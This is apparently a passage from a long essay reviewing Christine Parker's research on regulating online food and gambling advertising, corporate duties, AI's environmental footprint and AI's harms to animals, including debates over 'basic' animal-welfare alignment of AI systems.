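A few people can greatly affect totals like these. Two young men, called Jimmy and Noah in the study, saw 201 and 72 of the food ads, together more than a quarter of all those that young men saw. Northcott and colleagues allowed for this by calculating the share of food ads in each volunteer's feed and comparing the medians. Young men still had the highest median, 2.8 per cent, but that is only about one ad in 36. The averages also don't show how concentrated the ads could be. Jimmy once saw seven in about five minutes, while 71 per cent of volunteers saw none.

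Like the Observatory's other data, the study cannot show whether the advertisers or Facebook's software produced the pattern. A ban that applies only to advertisers, as the Australian government proposed, would not hold Facebook responsible if its software had learned to produce the pattern.

The evidence for including brands is good. Northcott and colleagues looked closely at 550 ads from KFC, McDonald's, Cadbury and 7-Eleven. Some showed no food, such as a McDonald's ad that turned the company's golden arches into the path of a bouncing football and a Cadbury ad that promoted the national women's rugby team. Others showed only coffee or vegetables. Even if the sample is not representative, it shows that a ban on pictures of unhealthy products would not cover any of these ads, and companies could easily make more of them.

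The study gives less support to the claim that a broad ban would benefit young adults and the wider community. Northcott and colleagues say their results "cannot be used to draw inferences" about the population. They did not measure what anybody ate, and most of the volunteers would have noticed little difference if the ads had disappeared. Some ads used characters from the Minions films or offered family games, so they were probably meant to appeal to children, but the study had no data from children and cannot show how many saw them. However, young people's true exposure may be higher than the study suggests, because it missed phones and TikTok.

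### From illegal ads to a duty of care

In *The right to a healthy online environment* (October 2026), Parker and her colleagues made a broader argument about lawful ads. They start by noting that governments have recently given regulators power to make platforms remove material such as live-streamed violence and child sexual abuse, but have paid much less attention to content that damages health without being violent or criminal. Parker is the first author, with Madeleine Stirling of the University of Melbourne and Hope Johnson, a legal scholar at QUT.

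Parker, Stirling and Johnson argue that platforms create surroundings that encourage an unhealthy diet by deciding which food ads each person sees, and how many. They call this an "algorithmic determinant of health", by analogy with social conditions, such as poor housing, that affect people's health. They appeal to human rights to argue that governments and platforms must both protect people from a steady flow of marketing that harms their health, even when each ad is lawful.

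They compared this standard with the food marketing policies of twelve major platforms that depend on advertising, and concluded that the platforms were not meeting their human rights obligations. Sacks and Looi (2020), in *The Advertising Policies of Major Social Media Platforms Overlook the Imperative*, had looked for the advertising policies of the 16 largest platforms, found 12, and reported that none comprehensively restricted unhealthy food ads. The two reviews addressed different questions, but neither gives much reason to expect platforms to solve the problem voluntarily. Human rights treaties mainly bind governments, so a platform can fall short of them without breaking any law, and the argument therefore has to end with a call for legislation.

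Parker, Stirling and Johnson consider the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act too narrow for this purpose. They prefer a digital duty of care, a legal duty on platforms to take steps to prevent foreseeable harm from their services, and see the EU's Digital Services Act as a promising example. The British law also imposes duties on platforms, so the two approaches differ mainly in which harms they cover. A duty to reduce risks to health could apply to seven fried chicken ads shown in five minutes, which a law about illegal or violent material would largely not cover. Parker and her co-authors say the same reasoning would work for alcohol and gambling.

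### Objections to making platforms responsible

Food and marketing companies argue that there is no ethical reason to restrict accurate and truthful advertising. The Observatory's evidence does not really refute this, since few of the food ads it collected were obviously false. Northcott and colleagues reply that governments should put children's right to a healthy online environment above the commercial interests of food companies. This argument is convincing for children, who are less able to recognise and resist marketing, but weaker for a 23-year-old man who likes fast food and may not mind hearing about a discount. For young adults, they argue that eating habits form at that age and that platforms know enough about people to exploit their weaknesses. That may justify limits on targeting more easily than a ban on every ad.

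The evidence that gambling ads cause harm is fairly strong. *Gambling advertising*, a Parliament of Australia policy brief from before the reforms, cites a 2023 systematic review which found that exposure to ads leads to more gambling, and that more exposure has a larger effect. For food, *Protecting Europe’s children from unhealthy food marketing* (2026), a campaign letter from the EU Food Policy Coalition, cites a World Health Organization finding of "unequivocal" evidence that marketing is related to childhood obesity, which is a weaker claim than saying marketing causes it. Northcott and colleagues cite an experiment in which television ads for healthy fast food meals made children like fast food more without leading them to choose healthier meals. This supports a ban on brand advertising, but the experiment covered only children and television, and there is much less evidence about young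 adults on Facebook.

The gambling industry's main practical objection is that a ban would drive customers to illegal offshore sites. Kai Cantwell, who led the industry body Responsible Wagering Australia, made this argument in 2024. The parliamentary brief contrasts it with the view of the gambling researcher Samantha Thomas, who pointed to evidence from Spain's regulator that gamblers did not move to illegal operators after advertising restrictions there. The BitStarz ads show that offshore casinos were advertising to Australians while licensed companies were still free to advertise, so the restrictions did not create the problem. But if licensed ads disappear and illegal ones do not, the illegal ones will face less competition for attention. The new law's other restrictions are therefore safe only if its measures against offshore operators work.

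Broadcasters and sporting bodies object that restrictions would lose them advertising money that pays for free television and community sport. Sporting bodies gave similar warnings before Western Australia restricted tobacco advertising in the 1980s, but major events found new sponsors. The EU Food Policy Coalition cites the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for the view that limits on marketing unhealthy products to children are among the most cost-effective policies. However, that view compares public spending with public benefit and does not show how television stations could replace the lost revenue.

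The objection that a duty of care is too vague seems to me the hardest to answer for food.

The gambling law also relies on "reasonable steps", but it specifies what those steps must achieve, and ACMA can add detailed requirements. No comparable standard exists for food ads. One burger ad does little harm and seven in a row might do more, but nobody has shown where the harm begins, so a platform could not be sure when it had done enough. A regulator could limit how often ads appear, and Northcott and colleagues' brand list suggests that deciding which ads to count is manageable.

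The Australian government announced in November 2024 that it would legislate a digital duty of care. Its effect on the ads in Parker's studies depends largely on whether it covers paid advertising and lawful products. A duty limited to illegal content would apply to BitStarz, which the 2026 gambling law already addresses, but would not change Jimmy's feed.

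## Regulating AI: company duties, the environment and animals, 2023 to 2026

A digital duty of care would protect a platform's users, but AI also affects other people, animals and the environment. Data centres need electricity, water and land, and farms and vehicles increasingly use AI in ways that affect animals. From 2023, Parker and her co-authors asked how the law should deal with these effects. Their broadest proposal was about companies in general.

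### What a company is for

In *Reconstituting the Contemporary Corporation through Ecologically Responsive Regulation*, Parker and Haines (2023) bring together corporate governance and business regulation, two areas of law that scholars usually study separately. Corporate governance shapes a company from within, mainly through its directors' duties, while business regulation imposes external rules on matters such as pollution and workplace safety. Parker and Haines describe two ways of combining these areas and argue that neither combination has prevented serious ecological damage.

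In the first model, directors pursue profit for shareholders, and regulators deal with harms one at a time through rules that interfere with business as little as possible. A director who sees the job this way has a reason to test the limits of every rule. Company law has struggled to establish even that directors must make sure their company obeys the law. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a Delaware court said directors had a duty to set up a system for monitoring compliance. But it was only approving a settlement, and it doubted the shareholders would have proved a breach at trial. Later courts have applied the duty only to the most serious failures.

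In Australia, ASIC has used "stepping stones" liability, in which it shows that a company broke the law and then that the directors failed to prevent the breach. So far it has mainly used this method for breaches of company law. Parker and Haines think the same principle could support a duty to comply with environmental and workplace laws, and they favour a statute that would require company officers to take reasonable steps to secure compliance.

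The second model combines responsive regulation with directors who consider workers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006, for example, recognises a range of these interests. Other reforms require companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions or investigate slavery in their supply chains. Parker and Haines see some promise in these reforms, but find that the broad duties tend to be voluntary and vague, while the binding ones are narrow. Directors also tend to weigh social concerns only as far as they affect the company's value. Reporting achieves little unless investors or campaigners respond to the reports.

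Their third model, "ecologically responsive" regulation, would require every company to put a socially or ecologically useful purpose before profit, and would support other forms of business, such as cooperatives. Regulators would start from ecological limits instead of treating each harm separately. Parker and Haines give the example of genetically modified seeds, which can leave farmers dependent on one industry's chemicals. Conventional regulation would deal separately with competition, chemical safety and the spread of single-crop farming. An ecological approach would treat dependence on single crops as the underlying problem and allow for several ways of producing food.

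Parker and Haines present this as an extension of responsive regulation. They add an ecological motive to the economic, social and normative ones in the earlier theory, and include in it the distress people feel at events such as the mass deaths of fish in Australia's Menindee Lakes. But they do not explain who would decide whether a company's purpose was good enough, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. A company could write down a purpose and not act on it, as with the empty compliance policies Parker had described in *The Open Corporation*.

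### The Centre's advice on AI law

In August 2023 the Centre responded to an Australian government discussion paper on AI. *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues, 2023) names the Sydney law professor Kimberlee Weatherall as lead author and lists 27 contributors, who did not necessarily agree with every point. The university's repository lists five authors, including Parker and Haines.

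The submission gave "qualified support" to a risk-based approach, in which developers identify and reduce the dangers of a system before releasing it. Weatherall and colleagues warned that this would fail unless firms that ignored the risks faced consequences. Australia has no national human rights statute, and people with complaints about privacy or discrimination must usually go first to a regulator, which concentrates on mediation. Mediation can solve one person's problem while leaving the faulty system in place. If a system harms many people slightly, a regulator may dismiss every complaint as too minor.

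Weatherall and colleagues therefore wanted class actions, individual rights to sue, and a right for advocacy groups to bring cases. Australian environmental law already gives conservation groups that right in some proceedings. They suggested publishing at least some risk assessments, because developers have an incentive to underestimate the danger of their own products. They generally preferred rules about activities and outcomes to rules about particular technologies, and called for public debate on limits on uses such as remote facial recognition.

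These proposals resemble Parker's earlier theory. The threat of a lawsuit would serve the same function as the upper levels of the enforcement pyramid, and advocacy groups would gain the role that tripartism was meant to give them. This connection is an inference, since the submission's argument is based on gaps in Australian law rather than on that theory.

Weatherall and colleagues found that Australian law placed few environmental restrictions on AI developers. They recommended reviewing the rules on data centres, undersea cables, electronic waste and energy. They also pointed to the European Parliament's draft of the EU AI Act as a possible model for new AI law. The draft would have required developers to assess environmental risks and to build high-risk systems that could record their energy use.

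### How to estimate AI's footprint

In *Statactivism Up and Down the Stack*, Lenoir and Parker (2025) studied the people who produce these measurements. Théophile Lenoir, a researcher at the University of Milan, conducted the interviews for his doctorate and did most of the writing. Parker helped design and analyse the study and wrote part of the literature review.

Researchers can work from the bottom up, adding together the footprint of each component, or from the top down, starting with figures for a whole sector. When they estimate the emissions from training one model, the basic calculation is:

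emissions = power used by the hardware × running time × carbon intensity of the electricity

Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide released per unit of electricity. Weatherall and colleagues cite a survey of 95 models, 61 of which relied mainly on high-carbon sources such as coal and gas. Carbon intensity and training time explained most of the differences in emissions, and the power of the hardware mattered less. A developer could therefore cut emissions substantially by training the same model on a cleaner grid.

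This calculation covers training but not the model's later use, perhaps millions of times a day, or the making and disposal of the chips. The AI Now Institute's *Climate Justice & Labor Rights* (2023) describes life cycle analysis, which counts all of these stages. It is a better measure in principle, but manufacturers share little information about the components in their chips. Some researchers instead run experiments on computers at public universities, but the results may not reflect what happens inside private companies.

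The choice of what to include in an estimate can matter more than any measurement. Lenoir and Parker cite a review of estimates for information technology as a whole, which found that such choices could change the result by several orders of magnitude. *Beyond Counting Carbon* reports a similar problem for AI. It reworks a published calculation to follow principles common to the main accounting frameworks, which greatly changes the result.

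Lenoir and Parker appear to make a mistake of this kind in their own article. They write that the International Energy Agency expected AI's electricity use to double between 2024 and 2026 and equal Japan's. In February 2025, campaigners made the same comparison for all data centres in a joint statement published by ECOS, the Environmental Coalition on Standards. The campaigners' version is more plausible, because data centres also store files and stream video.

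Companies can also choose how to count emissions from electricity. A location-based figure reflects the energy that a data centre actually uses, while a market-based figure takes account of the company's purchases of green energy. Lenoir and Parker cite an estimate that the market-based method gives results six times lower. If a company's data centres emitted 600,000 tonnes a year by the location-based method, the market-based figure would be about 100,000 tonnes. If the company then doubled its electricity use and everything else stayed the same, its location-based emissions would rise to 1.2 million tonnes, but it could publish a market-based figure of about 200,000 tonnes, a third of the original location-based figure.

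Forecasts leave even more room for choice. Microsoft and the consulting firm PwC predicted in 2019 that AI would cut global emissions by 4 per cent by making farming, energy and transport more efficient. Schneider Electric, which sells energy equipment, estimated that energy demand could grow to between 2 and 13 times its 2025 level. Lenoir and Parker contrast these predictions, but both could come true, because one is about emissions across the world economy and the other is about energy demand. Neither therefore shows whether AI would do more good than harm.

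*Beyond AI as an environmental pharmakon* (2025), which the University of Melbourne lists among Parker's articles, takes its title from a Greek word that can mean both a remedy and a poison. The two forecasts show both the appeal and the limits of that image. A single verdict on "AI" covers both software that balances an electricity grid and software that finds oil. The subtitle's phrase "reopening the problem-space" of machine learning's carbon footprint suggests a wider inquiry than adding up benefits and harms.

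### Why activists and companies both want numbers

"Statactivism" is a term from the French scholar Isabelle Bruno and her colleagues for using statistics to challenge authority. Between March and September 2024, Lenoir interviewed nine people who use statistics about AI in this way, six in France and three in the United States. Some worked in technology companies and others in government or campaign groups. Several had helped the French standards body AFNOR write a guide to "frugal AI". The interviews can show what dilemmas these people face, but nine are too few to show how common each dilemma is.

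A senior researcher at a large technology company wanted to show software developers an emissions figure as they worked. The researcher cared little about the exact figure, because developers had no number at all and so no reason to stop and think. But an employee of a French environmental group complained that companies "hide behind the need for measurement" when they already know what to do. Another interviewee thought that performance targets kept companies from discussing whether to change their business. Measurement can prompt or delay discussion of the environment, depending on who controls the next step.

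The main disagreement was between efficiency and frugality. Efficiency means getting the same output from fewer resources. Frugality also involves considering whether anyone needs the output. One member of the AFNOR group asked whether an AI system for finding new oil fields could count as frugal if it used less data and computing. Such a system might do well on an efficiency test, but the oil it found would add to emissions.

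Making AI more efficient can also increase its total energy use. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) apply Jevons' paradox to AI. The paradox is that making a resource cheaper to use leads people to use more of it. If a new model needs half the energy for each answer but people ask for three times as many answers, total energy use rises by half.

Lenoir and Parker conclude that numbers are essential for drawing attention to the problem, but that major change has to go beyond them. They connect frugality with reducing overall consumption and finding other business models, and point out that deciding whether AI is necessary does not always require measurement. This is reasonable, but while an engineer can show that one system uses less electricity than another, somebody else has to answer the harder political question of whether a chatbot, a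 medical scanner or an advertising system deserves the electricity, and Lenoir and Parker do not say who that should be.

The interviewees also worried about depending on the industry they criticised. Some organised like-minded colleagues inside their companies, and one left because the company was increasing its emissions while claiming not to. Campaigners faced a similar problem with donors, and one said there was "no clean money". Google Australia is an industry partner of Parker's own research centre, ADM+S, though the article states that the company had no involvement in the work.

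Putting pressure on managers with embarrassing figures may have become harder since the interviews. In Data & Society's *Climate Conscious Tech Workers* (2026), a speaker said that companies no longer had to pretend to care as much about their net-zero commitments, and that chief executives now put investment in AI first.

Lenoir and Parker's findings point to a weakness in meta-regulation, which relies partly on companies evaluating themselves. A company that picks its own accounting method can meet its target while its emissions grow, and employees have little power to insist on a better measure. Lenoir and Parker do not themselves link these findings to Parker's regulatory theory.

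### Harm to animals

Parker's work on animals and AI is mostly with Simon Coghlan, of the University of Melbourne's School of Computing and Information Systems. In *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, Coghlan and Parker (2023) developed a framework for identifying ways AI could hurt sentient animals (those capable of feeling). They illustrated it with examples from research and news reports, so it does not measure how often these harms happen.

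Faunalytics, an animal research group, summarises the framework in *How Might AI Harm Animals?* as covering intentional and unintentional harm, and direct and indirect harm. A poacher who used wildlife-tracking software to find and kill a rhino would cause intentional harm. Parker and Coghlan (2026) give examples that fit the other types in *Governing AI's Impact on Nonhuman Animals*, an abstract for a conference in Singapore. A self-driving car that hit a dog would cause direct but unintentional harm. A chatbot that repeated prejudices against animals from its training data could cause indirect harm by influencing how people treat them.

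Farming is harder to classify. AI can monitor animals' health, but it can also let a farm reduce human oversight and intensify production. The farmer intends to confine the animals, though perhaps not to make them suffer, and the practice may be legal.

The philosopher Leonie Bossert objected that the framework paid too little attention to how AI could benefit animals. In their 2024 reply, Coghlan and Parker agreed that improving animals' lives should be an important goal. They defended the focus on harm by arguing that some of people's strongest duties to animals are duties not to hurt them, and that regulators already use risk assessments to prevent serious harm. The second point is a good practical reason, since adding animals to an existing assessment is easier than creating a new duty to help them. By 2026 Parker and Coghlan were writing more about benefits, including the use of AI in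 conservation and veterinary care.

### Guidelines and "basic" alignment

Yip Fai Tse and Peter Singer (2023), in *AI ethics*, counted 72 statements of AI ethics and found only one, from the Serbian government, that included animals. They argued that if animals matter morally and AI affects them, AI ethics should take them into account. They thought the United Nations' principle against using AI to cause harm already covered animals by implication. *AI Ethics Guidelines: Time to Include Animals* (2026), another of Parker's articles, calls in its title for guidelines to include them. An explicit reference would make animals harder to overlook, because a developer can easily read "harm" as harm to people.

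A second dispute is about how much protection for animals to ask for in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. *AI Alignment*, which Singer and Tse wrote with Soenke Ziesche and another colleague, argues that people should prevent harm to animals when they can do so without significant sacrifice, and that AI systems should therefore show at least a "basic" concern for animal welfare. This standard is deliberately modest, so even someone who puts human interests first could accept it. *Why current language models should align*, by the advocacy group Animal Ethics, also considers basic alignment more achievable than "strong" alignment, which would accept significant sacrifices of other goals to avoid harming animals.

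Parker's *Beyond 'Basic' AI-Animal Alignment* (2026) responds to that proposal and, as its title indicates, finds the basic standard insufficient. In farming, for example, giving hens more space usually costs money, so a rule that applies only when the cost is small could leave the largest harms unaddressed.

Parker and Coghlan's conference abstract describes a more demanding approach in more detail. They want the law to recognise that animals have a legitimate interest in how people develop and use AI, to include animals in risk assessments, and to make developers and users show responsibility and care for them. They also want permanent institutions to represent animals in AI governance. They themselves link this plan to Parker's earlier work by naming ecological regulation as one of its sources. The call for representation also resembles tripartism, though they do not mention it. A hen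 needs somebody to complain on her behalf, whereas an underpaid restaurant worker can call a union or a journalist.

One objection is that nobody knows exactly what an AI system should do for animals. *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a target becomes less certain as it becomes more specific. Many people can agree on compassion, but far fewer would agree to replace all animal farming with meat grown from cells. A representative body could help by debating such questions in public. However, it would face the same uncertainty, and somebody would have to choose its members.

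Another objection is commercial. *Which types of AI alignment research*, on the same forum, predicts that users will dislike a chatbot that raises animal welfare when they ask for dinner ideas, and that further training will remove the habit. There is some evidence that training can at least affect how a model treats animal welfare. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*, trained one copy of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on artificial documents that expressed concern for animals, and another on documents about urban density. After both were trained further to follow instructions, the first scored 55.7 per cent on a test of avoiding harm to animals and the second 44.8 per cent. The extra documents did not significantly change the model's results on safety and capability tests.

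The experiment does not settle the commercial objection, because a chatbot that follows its instructions may still annoy customers with its advice. It also concerns only what a chatbot writes. A farm's monitoring system could work as designed and still help the farmer keep more animals in worse conditions. In such cases, Parker and Coghlan look beyond AI law to farm welfare standards, which can limit what the farmer does with the system.
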